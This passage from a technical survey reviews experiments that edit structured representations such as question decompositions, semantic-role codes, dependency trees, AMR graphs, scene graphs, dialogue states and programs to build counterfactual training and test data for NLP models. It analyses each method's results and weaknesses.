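For the training experiment, Geva and colleagues ran the pipeline on the training sets and added the generated examples to the original data. They capped the number of examples from each rule at 3%, 5% or 10% of the training set's size so that AppendBool would not dominate. The main model on DROP was TASE, a version of RoBERTa with special components for counting, arithmetic and picking out words in the passage.

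TASE's consistency on DROP, the share of questions for which the model gets every variant right, rose from 35.7% to 48.9%. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the true answer, hardly changed on the original development set (83.5 to 83.7). Consistency also rose from 24.3% to 48.2% for a TASE model trained on IIRC, and from 5.1% to 9.6% for UnifiedQA on DROP.

TASE's consistency also rose on the variants that crowd workers had approved, from 55.7% to 66.3%. This suggests that its improvement on the generated test set didn't come mainly from learning the pipeline's mistakes, which was possible because the same software made the training and test examples. Geva and colleagues introduced a smaller bias when they chose the cap by keeping whichever of the three versions scored best on the generated test set, so the reported gains are somewhat optimistic.

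The gains did not carry over to variations that people had written. On the DROP contrast set, which specialists wrote for Gardner and colleagues, TASE's F1 went from 60.4 to 61.1 and UnifiedQA's from 30 to 29.6, and neither change was significant. Geva and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that training on one phenomenon may not help with others. It also fits the prediction that a model trained on edits to only some of the relevant features learns little about the rest. The mix of rules makes the result less surprising. TASE can't answer yes/no questions on DROP, so its test left out AppendBool, and about two thirds of the remaining questions came from PruneStep. Removing a step mostly yields a simpler question, such as one about a town's adult population instead of its adult population excluding seniors. Before this training, TASE scored almost 50 points lower on these questions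 than on the originals, and training on them would be enough to raise its consistency.

Something similar probably happened on HotpotQA, where a BERT-based model improved from 49.9 to 81.9 F1 on the generated set. Before the extra training, it had lost 80 to 90 points on the generated yes/no questions. Fewer than 10% of HotpotQA's own questions take a yes/no answer, so much of the improvement may come from learning to handle that format.

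The experiment has no control group with an equal number of new questions from another source, so it can't show that editing the steps was better than getting extra examples in an easier way.

### Tailor's control codes

*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) works with single sentences. Its representation comes from PropBank, a scheme for labelling a sentence's verb and its arguments. In the sentence "In the operating room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the doctor is the agent, the athlete is the patient (the one acted upon) and the opening phrase gives the location.

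Tailor turns these labels into control codes, short instructions placed in front of the text. The code for the verb gives its base form, voice and tense. The code for an argument gives its role, some keywords, and how strictly the generator must follow them. The generator may have to reproduce the keywords exactly, include them in a longer phrase, or invent the phrase freely. The sentence follows the codes, with blanks where the generator should write. The generator is T5-base, which Ross and colleagues fine-tuned on OntoNotes, a collection of texts with hand-labelled roles.

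To edit a sentence, one changes the codes and has the generator fill in the blanks. Changing the tense gives "the doctor comforts the athlete". Swapping the agent and patient keywords gives "the athlete comforted the doctor". Several edits can also be made at once, such as changing the tense, adding detail to the patient and replacing the location with a time.

Text outside the blanks stays the same, so unintended changes are easier to limit than in Break, Perturb, Build, where the generator rewrites the whole question from its steps. Ross and colleagues scored how well the parts that changed matched the parts meant to change. The score was 67.4% when they blanked only the argument to be edited. It dropped by 3% when they blanked two more arguments, and by 6% when they added six spare blanks. But the spare blanks let the generator put a new phrase where it sounded most natural.

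### Why the generator ignored its codes

Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next word, given the codes and the text so far. In real sentences the codes always match the target, and the surrounding text is often enough to predict it, so a generator can do well while making little use of the codes. Ross and colleagues give the example of a sentence that starts with "In the operating room", with codes that make the athlete the agent and the doctor the patient. The generator may still write that the doctor comforted the athlete, because that is the more natural event there. The result is an unrealized edit, which happens most easily with the unusual meanings that counterfactual data need.

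Their remedy was unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, had invented to stop language models from repeating themselves. In continuations that their model wrote by always picking the likeliest word, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The usual loss for a correct word with probability p is −log p. For words that should *not* appear, Welleck and colleagues added the loss

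−log(1 − p).

An unwanted word adds 2.3 to the loss when its probability is 0.9 but only 0.11 when its probability is 0.1, so training lowers the probability of unwanted words.

Ross and colleagues applied the penalty to whole sentences. They kept a real sentence as the target but altered its codes so they no longer matched it, for example by labelling the doctor as the patient, and penalised the generator for producing the sentence. They created up to three negative samples per input by altering the roles and verb forms, the keywords, or the strictness of the keywords. The final training set had 223,000 positive and 541,000 negative samples. Training rewarded the generator for producing a sentence from matching codes and penalised it for producing the same sentence from conflicting ones, so the generator had to use the codes to tell the cases apart. Counterfactual pairs are meant to work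 on a classifier in the same way.

On 1,000 sentences with randomly altered codes, the generated phrase had the requested role 70.5% of the time and the requested content 64.5% of the time. Without the negative samples, the rates were 60.3% and 45.1%. Verbs were easier, with the right tense in 80.3% of cases, compared with 70.2% without the negative samples.

As a side effect of the penalty, the generator produced gibberish for 12 of 300 inputs, mostly strings of Romanian words such as "sanatate" (health). Ross and colleagues suspect that producing words that hardly ever occur in English text was an easy way to avoid the penalised sentences. Such output is easy to filter out.

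The 70.5% control rate comes from a round-trip check that relies on a parser's reading of the generated sentence, so the other 29.5% of edits did not necessarily fail. To test the check, one of the researchers judged 98 generated phrases by hand. The correlation between the parser's verdicts and the human's was 0.51 for Tailor and 0.49 for the version without negative samples, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A correlation of 0.5 would mean agreement on three phrases out of four if half the phrases were correct and the parser erred equally in both directions. The check is good enough to compare two generators over a thousand sentences, but too weak to decide whether a particular training example is sound.

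The researcher also found that the random codes made 14 of the 98 phrases impossible to generate, because the role, the keywords and the position of the blank conflicted. If the main test had a similar share of impossible requests, a perfect generator would have scored about 86%.

Ross and colleagues also used Tailor to draft contrast sets for people to label, and the results show how the choice of structure limits the edits. One task was to change what a prepositional phrase attaches to. In "a diverse range of food at all prices", "at all prices" describes the food, and an edit might make it modify the verb instead. Tailor produced at least one usable edit in ten attempts for 82% of sentences when changing the attachment from noun to verb, but for only 48% when changing it from verb to noun. PropBank roles attach to verbs, so Tailor has a code for a phrase that modifies a verb but none for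 a phrase that modifies a noun inside an argument, and the verb-to-noun edit can't be specified directly.

### Swapping who did what to whom

The training experiment with Tailor concerned inference between sentences and built on *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020). Models trained on crowd-written sentence pairs tend to predict that one sentence entails another whenever the second reuses the first one's words. HANS, a test set generated from templates, measures this tendency. For example, "The lawyer saw the actor" doesn't entail "The actor saw the lawyer", but a model that relies on shared words predicts that it does. Half of the HANS pairs are entailments, so guessing scores 50%.

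Min and colleagues swapped subject and object in training sentences by rule. The original sentence became the premise, the swapped version became the hypothesis, and the label was non-entailment. Ross and colleagues did the same by exchanging agent and patient in Tailor's codes. They added 10,987 of these pairs to the 549,367 in the SNLI training data, about 2%, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-base 20 times on each training set. The accuracies below are in per cent:

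| Training data | SNLI test | HANS, all | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 91.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 | 30.5 |
| With Min and colleagues' swaps | 91.0 | 67.5 | 95.8 | 39.2 |
| With Tailor's swaps | 91.1 | 70.5 | 81.3 | 59.7 |

The 5.8-point gain on HANS is the average of a 29.2-point rise in accuracy on pairs where shared words are misleading and a 17.7-point fall on pairs where they point to the right answer, since HANS has equal numbers of both. On data where about 38% of such pairs are non-entailments, the augmented and unaugmented models would do equally well, and below that share the unaugmented model would do better. The share is much lower in ordinary crowd-written data; Min and colleagues note that the word-overlap rule is almost never wrong in MNLI. Even so, the SNLI score stayed the same, so predicting entailment less often did no measurable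 harm on ordinary pairs.

The models may rely less on the word-overlap shortcut without understanding word order any better. Every added pair had complete word overlap and the same label, so a model could fit them by predicting "entailment" less often when the words match. A calculation from signal detection theory suggests that this accounts for much of the change. It assumes that the model gives every pair a score, that the scores of entailments and non-entailments form two equally wide bell curves, and that the model predicts "entailment" above some threshold. The accuracies in the table then put the two curves 1.8 standard deviations apart for the model trained on SNLI alone, 1.5 after Min and colleagues' swaps and 1.1 after Tailor's. On this reading, the models became less biased towards "entailment" but no better at telling the two classes apart, and lowering the first model's bias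 directly would have achieved more. The calculation gives reason to doubt that the models learned to use word order but doesn't rule it out, because the bell curves are a strong assumption for a test made of many different templates and estimates near 99% accuracy are unstable.

Min and colleagues' own experiments are partial evidence against the explanation that the model only becomes more reluctant to answer "entailment". They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with at most 1,215 added pairs. Accuracy rose from 28% to 73% where word overlap was misleading, but fell where it was a good guide. The gains were very uneven. The model reached 100% on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, and improved on constructions absent from the added data, such as relative clauses (33% to 83%). It reached only 13% on misleading passive sentences, though a general reluctance should have helped there too. Min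 and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented much of the relevant grammar and needed only a few examples to start using it.

Tailor probably outperforms the rule-based swaps because it applies to more sentences. Ross and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues' rules work only on sentences with certain grammatical patterns, while Tailor can swap the agent and patient of almost any verb. Both methods edit a sentence's structure, so this comparison of a broad edit with a narrow one doesn't test structured editing against free rewriting.

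The swapped sentences are often absurd. Tailor's hypotheses include "A bike is riding a lady in shorts" and "Drums are playing a band in the parade". Absurdity therefore became a sign of non-entailment, an off-target change that correlates perfectly with the label. This can't explain the gain on HANS, because sentences about doctors, lawyers and actors seeing one another are still plausible when the roles are swapped. It might matter in other uses, and filtering for natural-sounding text only partly solves the problem, because Ross and colleagues had already discarded the quarter of the outputs with the lowest likelihood under a language model.

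Some labels were also wrong, because swapping the subject and object doesn't always change the meaning. For example, "The buyer met the seller" entails "The seller met the buyer." Min and colleagues accepted this noise, and it did not reduce their model's accuracy on MNLI.

### What the two experiments support together

In both experiments, a modest amount of structurally edited data greatly changed a model's behaviour on tests that resembled the edits, with almost no loss in performance on the original task. Neither experiment showed a general improvement. TASE did not improve on questions that people had varied by hand, and the inference models became more accurate on one half of HANS but less accurate on the other. The Tailor study has better evidence of transfer because its test sentences came from an independent source, although that source targets the same weakness as the swaps.

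Both systems also had more trouble producing correct text with a correct label than editing the structure. Most of the faulty questions in Break, Perturb, Build had a correct parse, and Tailor's generator needed half a million negative samples to follow the codes about two thirds of the time. Much better generators now exist, so rates such as 55.1% and 64.5% are a poor guide to what a pipeline could achieve today. But a stronger generator doesn't add to a short list of edit rules, and the flat result on the human contrast set is probably due more to the rules than to BART.

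### The same design with newer models

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) starts from questions already broken down into steps. A language model converts the steps into a chain of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and replaces every object with an invented one. If one step's answer is the next step's subject, the model changes that subject to match. It then rewrites the passages to fit the new chain but leaves the question unchanged. *Break, Perturb, Build* instead changes the question and keeps the original passage.

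Yun and colleagues used the result as a test set and did not train on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 59.1% of the questions exactly right with the original passages and 50.9% with the rewritten ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 35.0% to 24.8%. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of setting aside memorised facts. Errors in the rewritten passages would also lower the scores, and the study has no equivalent of Geva and colleagues' crowd-worker audit to separate the two causes. Yun and colleagues warn that the generating model may leave traces of style that other models could exploit.

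*CECOR* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) applies the same design to training. The task is to correct a false claim using evidence, which requires pairs of false and true claims. GPT-4o mini (2024) breaks a true claim into steps that look up a fact, verify a statement or combine earlier results. It then corrupts one step and writes a new claim. For instance, a claim about which of two writers had the wider range of professions becomes a claim about which had the narrower range. A filter removes claims that are unchanged, clumsy, too simple or still consistent with the evidence. A smaller model is then trained to turn the false claims back into true ones.

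Filtering mattered less than the 2021 failure rates would suggest. On SARI, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a system keeps, adds and deletes the right words, T5-base scored 76.8 with filtered data and 76.0 with unfiltered data. A small Llama model benefited more, with its rating from a language-model judge rising from 0.25 to 0.34. Checks may matter more for other tasks. Rafiuddin and colleagues rewrite the words and use graphs only for checking. Sentiment models trained on their validated edits scored 74.6% on counterfactual test pairs, compared with 68.7% for edits from a prompt alone and 62.8% for the original data.

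Zhu and colleagues compared their data with data from LIFE, an earlier token-editing method that masks a short span of a true claim and fills in something false. They trained the same T5-base model on each dataset. On HOVER, a set of claims that need several pieces of evidence, the model scored 76.8 when trained on the step-level errors and 45.1 when trained on LIFE's data. Leaving every claim unchanged scores 63.0, so the model trained on LIFE's data did worse than making no changes. But Zhu and colleagues had made the HOVER test claims with their own error-injection method, which favours their training data, just as Geva and colleagues' test favoured their own data.

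On FECDATA, a set of simpler claims with corrections by human annotators, the HOVER-trained model that learned from step-level errors scored 63.4 and the one that learned from LIFE's errors scored 45.0. Leaving the claims unchanged scores 56.1. Training on step-level errors therefore produced a gain on errors that the pipeline did not create, which Break, Perturb, Build never achieved. When both methods built their training data from FECDATA itself, the gap shrank from 18 points to 8 (69.3 against 61.4), so part of LIFE's problem was corrupting complex claims. The cause of the remaining gap is uncertain, because GPT-4o mini wrote the step-level errors and a much smaller trained model wrote LIFE's.

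## Training experiments that edit graphs and dialogue states

Researchers have also edited structures that record the grammar of a sentence, its meaning, the contents of an image, or what a user has asked a booking system for. The choice of structure matters because an edit can be clean only if the structure records everything that has to change along with the edited part.

### Grammatical gender in a dependency tree

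In English, a program can turn "he is an engineer" into "she is an engineer" by swapping one word. In Spanish, articles and adjectives must also match the gender of the noun. *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled") becomes *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta* when the engineer is a woman, so four of the six words change. A program that swaps only the noun produces *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto*, which is ungrammatical. A fixed list of extra swaps won't carry over to other languages, because agreement rules differ. Hebrew verbs, for example, agree with the noun in gender, unlike Spanish verbs.

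Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, wanted to balance the text that language models learn from, so that the models would associate professions less with one gender. A language model learns to predict the text itself, so the edited copies need no labels. Their program has four steps:

1. Parse the sentence into a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, and record each word's base form, part of speech and grammatical tags.
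2. Change the gender tag of one noun that denotes a person.
3. Infer which other tags have to change.
4. Put the base forms into the forms that the new tags require.

The third step uses a Markov random field, a model that scores all the tags in a sentence together:

P(tags | tree) ∝ ∏ φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

Here mᵢ is the tag of word i, and mⱼ is the tag of the word it depends on. The factor ψ, which the program learns from parsed text, is high when two tags usually occur together across that kind of grammatical link. The factor φ equals α if a word keeps its old tag and 1 if it doesn't, so a larger α means fewer changes. Zmigrod and colleagues set α to about 2.7, so once the noun is feminine, its article changes if ψ(feminine, feminine) is more than about 2.7 times ψ(masculine, feminine). Spanish articles nearly always agree with their nouns, so the ratio is far higher and *el* becomes *la*.

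The method can fail on nouns joined by "and", which don't have to agree in gender. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it can make the engineer female and leave the writer male, because the tree doesn't record that both nouns refer to one person. Adding that information would create loops, and the exact inference method works only on trees.

The program made 74% of the required tag changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, judged against sentences that native speakers had edited by hand. Hand-written agreement rules made 51% and 40%. Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, either without edited copies, with copies made by word swaps, or with copies made through the tree. They measured stereotyping as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability a model assigns to "the good engineer" in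 the masculine to the probability it assigns to the feminine. Editing through the tree reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

The published phrase probabilities for the Spanish word for "engineer", averaged over four adjectives (good, bad, smart and beautiful), show what each method does. Grammaticality is the log-ratio between the probabilities of a correct phrase and one with a gender mismatch.

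| | Original text | Word swaps | Tree edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender preference (0 is none) | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Grammaticality (higher is better) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.7 |

Word swaps reduced the gender preference for this noun but made the model favor ungrammatical phrases. With all four adjectives, the model trained on swapped text gave the mismatched *El ingeniera* a higher probability than *El ingeniero*, since the swaps had put many such phrases in its training data. (For "the good engineer", the paper prints a stereotyping score of 6.2 after word swaps, but the probabilities beside it give 3.8.) Hebrew was the only language where the tree method had no advantage over word swaps in grammaticality, which fits the method's lower accuracy in that language.

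### Meaning graphs and false summaries

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) records what a sentence means and ignores most of its grammar. In slightly simplified notation, the graph for "Hingis ended a two-year ban" is:

```
(e / end-01
   :ARG0 (h / Hingis)
   :ARG1 (b / ban-01
            :ARG2 h
            :duration 2 years))
```

The top concept is ending. ARG0 marks who ends something and ARG1 marks what ends, much like the agent and patient in Tailor's semantic roles. The letter h appears twice because Hingis is also the person under the ban, a kind of link the dependency tree couldn't record. But AMR has no tense or articles, so whatever turns the graph back into text has to add them.

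Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023) used such graphs in *AMRFact* to train a detector that judges whether an article supports a one-sentence summary. They parsed human-written summaries of news articles, edited the graphs to introduce errors, and converted the edited graphs to text with an existing AMR-to-text model. For each of the five kinds of edit, the table gives its share of the false summaries in the final data and the detector's average score when the researchers left that kind out. The average score with all five was 68.2.

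| Error | Edit to the graph | Share | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Add or remove a negation, or substitute an antonym ("ended" to "began") | 35.9% | 66.0 |
| Entity | Swap agent and patient, or replace a name or number | 33.8% | 66.5 |
| Circumstance | Change a time or place, or strengthen a modal ("permit" to "obligate") | 10.6% | 64.9 |
| Discourse link | Reverse the order of events, or cause and effect | 3.7% | 63.4 |
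| Out of article | Insert a name, time or place that the article doesn't mention | 16.2% | 64.6 |

The rarest kind of error had the largest effect, as expected if a detector learns little about errors missing from its training data. But fewer than 300 examples account for that 4.8-point drop, and random variation between training runs may have contributed to it.

Some of the generated summaries were still true, which makes them unrealized edits with the wrong label, and others contradicted the article too blatantly to be useful. Qiu and colleagues therefore applied two filters. The first discards a summary if a model trained on inference between sentences gives a score above 0.9 that the original summary entails it. The second uses another model to discard summaries that stray too far from the article. The pipeline produced 141,570 summaries intended to be false, and the final data contain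 about 7,900 of them, with an equal number of true summaries.

These filters don't check whether anything else changed. In the published examples for the Hingis summary, the versions meant to show a wrong name, a wrong date and a wrong order of events each also replace "ended" with "began".

Qiu and colleagues also applied their filters to two earlier datasets to see how much the filters contributed. FactCC changes words by rule, for instance by negating a sentence or swapping names. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) blanks out parts of a summary and has a model fill them with wrong content. Qiu and colleagues trained the same pretrained model on each dataset and tested it on summaries by recent systems. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on true and false summaries. Guessing gives a score of 50.

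| Training data | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 57.4 | 65.8 |
| Falsesum | 52.6 | 56.0 |
| AMRFact | 61.1 | 68.2 |

Filtering added 7.1 points to AMRFact and 8.4 to FactCC, which uses rule-based edits. AMRFact beat FactCC by 3.7 points without filters and 2.4 with them. With filters, almost all of that advantage came from one of the two collections of news summaries (72.3 against 67.9), and the two methods were nearly level on the other (64.1 against 63.8). Discarding bad examples therefore helped more than using a graph to generate the examples. AMRFact's result is still respectable, since a prompted GPT-4 Turbo scored 67.9 on the same test.

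The list of edits also limited what the detector learned. Qiu and colleagues examined 50 summaries that the benchmark labelled inconsistent but the detector had accepted. In 14 of them, the problem was an added detail that wasn't in the article. In 8 of these, the detail was true, such as calling the rugby player Martyn Williams a former Wales captain. None of the five edits deliberately adds true information that the article doesn't support.

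### When only the false examples are generated

In AMRFact, people wrote all the true summaries and a model wrote all the false ones. Any pattern specific to the AMR-to-text model's output is therefore an off-target change that predicts the label perfectly. Such patterns seem likely, because GPT-4 Turbo rated the coherence of the false summaries at only 3.01 out of 5, though FactCC's scored lower, at 2.24. A detector that learns to reject clumsy sentences would do well on the training data but gain little from this at test time, when summarisation models have written both the true and the false summaries.

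Falsesum has the same asymmetry, and Utama and colleagues measured how much it reveals. Their structure is looser than a graph. A parser extracts predicates (mostly verbs) and their arguments from the article and the summary. The program puts them in two shuffled lists and blanks out some of those spans in the summary. A T5 model then learns to restore the original summary. The lists include the right spans in about half of its training examples. In the rest, the model has to come up with the content itself. A control code marks which kind of example it is. To make false examples, the program always removes the right spans from the lists. Under one code, the model then fills the blanks with the wrong material from the article, so that "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" becomes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". Under the other, it invents content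 that isn't in the article.

Like Tailor, Falsesum changes only the blanked parts of a text, but these edits still leave traces. Utama and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise false summaries without seeing the article. Its accuracy was 69.4% on Falsesum, 82.2% on FactCC, and 78.5% on DocNLI, a dataset made partly by replacing words with a language model, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of the 69.4% may be legitimate, because a false summary can be implausible in itself, but a detector could still learn a good deal from Falsesum without reading the articles. Qiu and colleagues do not include such a test of AMRFact in their main results.

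The labels are also imperfect. In a hand check of 200 generated summaries, 86% of those with misplaced content and 81% of those with invented content were actually false. In the rest, the model had often picked a phrase close to the original or guessed the missing words correctly.

Utama and colleagues mixed 100,000 Falsesum examples with ordinary inference data, and the resulting model averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 69.0 for the same number of FactCC examples. Qiu and colleagues got the opposite order when they used a different base model and test and left out the ordinary inference data. The ranking of such datasets evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

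Utama and colleagues also tested whether pairing each false summary with a true one matters. They kept either the true or the false summary from each pair and used more articles to keep the number of examples the same. The average fell by 1.1 points, compared with 5.0 when they removed the false summaries with misplaced content. In this task, the kinds of error in the data mattered much more than pairing.

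Generating both members of the pair is one way to avoid the asymmetry. *HNC* (2026) does this for image captions using scene graphs, which list the objects in an image, their attributes and their relations. Fixed templates produce both the true and the false caption, and both get the same grammatical corrections. The wrong value comes from elsewhere in the same image, so it isn't obviously out of place. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses such captions for testing. GPT-4o mini writes the true caption from part of a scene graph, with instructions to add no objects or relations. Replacing one object, attribute or relation then makes the caption false. The two captions share most of their wording, so they can't be told apart by GPT-4o mini's writing habits.

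### Answers from a scene graph

Scene graphs can also supply the new label. In *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) used GQA, a dataset of questions about images with a scene graph for each image. They edited the questions by template and left the graphs unchanged. For "Is there a fence near the puddle?", the program replaces "fence" with "wall", finds no wall in the graph, and records the answer "no". If it can't find a replacement that yields a definite answer, it skips the question. The two versions use nearly the same words, so very little can change besides the intended edit. However, the method only covers questions that match one of six templates, about 22% of the validation set.

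Two strong models of the time did much worse on the edited questions:

| Model | Training data | Original questions | Edited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | GQA | 64.9% | 51.5% |
| MAC | GQA plus edited questions | 64.4% | 68.4% |
| LXMERT | GQA | 83.9% | 67.2% |
| LXMERT | GQA plus edited questions | 82.6% | 77.2% |

Both models scored lowest on edited questions in which the program had changed the relation, for example from "to the right of" to "to the left of", which always reverses the answer. MAC scored 71% on the originals of these questions and 38% on the edited versions. A model that ignored the relation would answer both versions the same way and be right on exactly one, so its two scores would add up to 100. MAC's add up to 109, which suggests that it largely ignored "left" and "right". LXMERT scored 93% and 55%, which add up to 148.

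Average accuracy also doesn't show how inconsistent the models were across versions of a question. LXMERT answered about 67% of the edited questions correctly whether the program made one variant per question or up to five. But its consistency, which requires a correct answer to every version, fell from 63.4% with one variant to 46.1% with up to five.

In their training experiment, Bitton and colleagues added about 80,000 edited questions to GQA's 943,000. The results were very similar when they removed an equal number of original questions, so the improvement doesn't come from having more data. However, the test questions came from the same six templates as the added training questions, and accuracy on the original questions fell slightly.

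The accuracy of the labels depends on the graphs, which people annotated by hand. The method treats an object missing from the graph as missing from the image, so if the annotators overlooked a couch, "Do you see either a brown chair or couch?" gets the answer "no". Crowd workers agreed with the recorded answer for 76.6% of the original questions and 72.3% of the edited ones, and graph errors explain 3.5 points of that difference. *HNC* partly guards against this problem. When the graph doesn't contain a spatial relation, the program checks the positions of the two objects in the image before treating a caption as false.

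### Changing what a user asks for

A dialogue state tracker reads a conversation and maintains a list of what the user wants, such as British food and a table at 18:00. Each item is a slot with a value. A tracker's training data already contain the correct list after every turn, so researchers can edit the list without first parsing the text.

*CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) edits the slots and values that the user's latest turn added to the list. It can drop a slot, change a value, or add a new slot, such as the number of diners. A generator then writes a new user turn from the edited list and the system's previous message, without access to the original wording. The edited list serves as the label for the new turn.

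The generator may omit a requested value or add one that wasn't requested, and each error has its own filter. An omission leaves the edit unrealized, so the program rejects any turn that doesn't contain all the new values. The generator may add a time when given the number of diners, because users in its training data often gave both in the same turn. A BERT classifier detects such extra slots with a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 93.5%. After filtering, human judges found that 96% to 99% of the edited turns matched their lists exactly. The original human turns matched theirs 85% of the time because the dataset contained annotation errors.

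Existing trackers did poorly on the edited conversations. In the hardest setting, a tracker called TRADE got the whole list right in only 18.6% of the edited test turns, compared with 49.4% of the original ones. Paraphrasing the turns by translating them into German and back lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Much of the drop on edited turns came from unfamiliar values. When Li and colleagues only replaced values in the original wording, which is a token edit, the trackers lost up to about 12 points with unseen values from the same dataset and about 10 more with values from outside it. New combinations of slots and new wording therefore account for only the remaining third or so of TRADE's drop.

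Training on edited conversations raised the accuracy of TripPy, the best of the three trackers, from 35.5% to 56.2% on the hardest edited test, which used outside values that differed from those in the training data. All three trackers also improved on the original test, with TripPy rising from 61.3% to 62.6%. This is better than the usual result, which is a large gain on the edited test and none elsewhere. The experiment did not compare this training with training on simple value replacements, so it is unknown how much regenerating the text contributed.

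As in AMRFact, a model writes the edited examples and people wrote the rest. In AMRFact, a classifier can get the label just by recognising the generator's style. The difference in authorship probably does less harm here, because edited turns can contain any slot and any value, so recognising the style helps a tracker very little in deciding which slots and values to predict.

### Graphs that a language model extracts

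Few datasets have hand-annotated graphs or states, but a language model can now produce a usable graph from almost any text or image. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs for the same problem as AMRFact, detecting claims that a document doesn't support. GPT-4o extracts a graph of relations from a document, a program picks a chain of three or four connected relations, and GPT-4o writes a claim that covers all of them. To make the unsupported example, GPT-4o removes one of those relations from the document and leaves the claim unchanged.

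This method edits the document instead of the claim, which reverses the usual approach. Since the same claim appears with both labels, a detector can't learn the label from the claim's style. It could still learn from the document's style, because GPT-4o has rewritten only the unsupported version. No model has to judge whether the claim holds, but the label is correct only if the deletion removes all support for the claim, including any other passage that implies the same fact.

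Lei and colleagues made 1,034 such pairs and about 14,600 further examples from question-answering datasets, and added them to the training data of MiniCheck, an earlier detector. With DeBERTa as the base model both before and after the addition, average balanced accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 74.1 to 77.2, above GPT-4o's 75.9. With two other base models, the gain was about one point. Leaving out either new source lowered DeBERTa's average by about half a point or less, while leaving out both lowered it by 3.1 points, so the pairs made from documents and the examples made from questions seem largely interchangeable.

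Another test of the detectors used new pairs, made by deleting evidence sentences that people had marked in Wikipedia's sources. The DeBERTa detector got both members right in 33.9% of pairs, compared with 26.5% for MiniCheck. Both figures are low, since random guessing can reach 25%. When the DeBERTa detector accepted a claim with the full document, it still accepted the claim 55% of the time after part of the evidence was deleted.

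*SceneAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits scene graphs to train models that reason about images. GPT-4o extracts a graph for an image and a question, and the model being trained writes a chain of reasoning from the image and the graph. A program then edits a part of the graph that the reasoning relied on by swapping the subject and object of a relation, replacing an element with another from the scene, removing an element, or adding an irrelevant one. The model writes new reasoning from the edited graph, and Direct Preference Optimization makes the original reasoning more probable relative to the new version.

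The table gives accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of whether models report what is really in an image, for two of the five models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-Next-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 26.8 |
| Good reasoning only | 53.3 | 39.4 |
| Preference pairs with answer-based negatives | – | 41.6 and 41.9 |
| Preference pairs with edited graphs | 58.3 | 46.9 |

In all five models, training on the good reasoning improved results more than the later training that contrasted it with bad reasoning. Preference pairs made from edited graphs still beat two earlier methods, which built pairs around the final answer, by about 5 points on LLaVA-Next. But the good and bad reasoning in each pair differ in more than the edit. According to the published algorithm, the model is given the image when it writes the good reasoning, but only the question and the edited graph when it writes the bad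 reasoning. Training may therefore reward signs that the model had the image, regardless of the edit. Adding an irrelevant element also tends to make the bad reasoning longer, so the model can use length to tell the two apart.

The choice of edits made little difference on this benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 58.3 with all four edits and between 57.2 and 58.0 when Wang and colleagues left out any one of them. On GQA, where questions depend directly on objects and their relations, the full method changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.6 points across the five models. If the edits had taught the models to read relations more accurately, the improvement should have been clearest on GQA.

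## Training experiments that edit programs and equations

Running the edited program or solving the edited equations gives the new label. In the pen problem, the label from `3 * 4 + 5` can therefore be wrong only if the program didn't match the problem to begin with or the new text doesn't match the program.

A wrong program can still lead to a correct label. Suppose the parser misreads the boxes of pens as `3 + 4 - 5`, and the edit changes this to `3 + 4 + 5`, which gives 12. If a model writes a new problem from the edited program alone, such as one about someone who has 3 pens, finds 4 and buys 5, then 12 is correct, though the problem is no longer a counterfactual version of the original. If the model adjusts the original wording instead, the boxes stay in the text and the label is wrong. Running the program doesn't reveal the mistake. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) makes the same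 point about models that solve maths problems by writing code, where the interpreter executes a mistaken program as reliably as a correct one.

### Functions with a hidden value

Vashishtha and colleagues used programs to train models on counterfactual questions in the strict sense, which involve something hidden. Each question is about a short Python function with a known input x and an unknown value r. The function is a small structural causal model in which x and r together determine the output, with r as the noise. In one of their functions, r is a whole number from 2 to 8:

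```
if x > 15:
    if r < 5:
        result = x + r
    else:
        result = r * x
else:
    result = r - x
```

Suppose the function returned −4 when x was 10, and the model is asked what it would have returned if x had been 20. The model first has to infer the hidden value r from r − 10 = −4, which gives r = 6. It then changes x to 20, keeps r at 6 and reruns the function, which gives 6 × 20 = 120. If the question includes the value of r, the model only has to run the function on a new input. Vashishtha and colleagues built both versions of their tests. Strong models of 2025, such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were 25–40% less accurate when r was hidden.

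The training functions return a remainder, so that several hidden values can fit one observation. If the function above returned its result modulo 3, an output of 2 for x = 10 would fit both r = 3 and r = 6. The answers for x = 20 would be 2 and 0, and a response would have to give both to count as an exact match.

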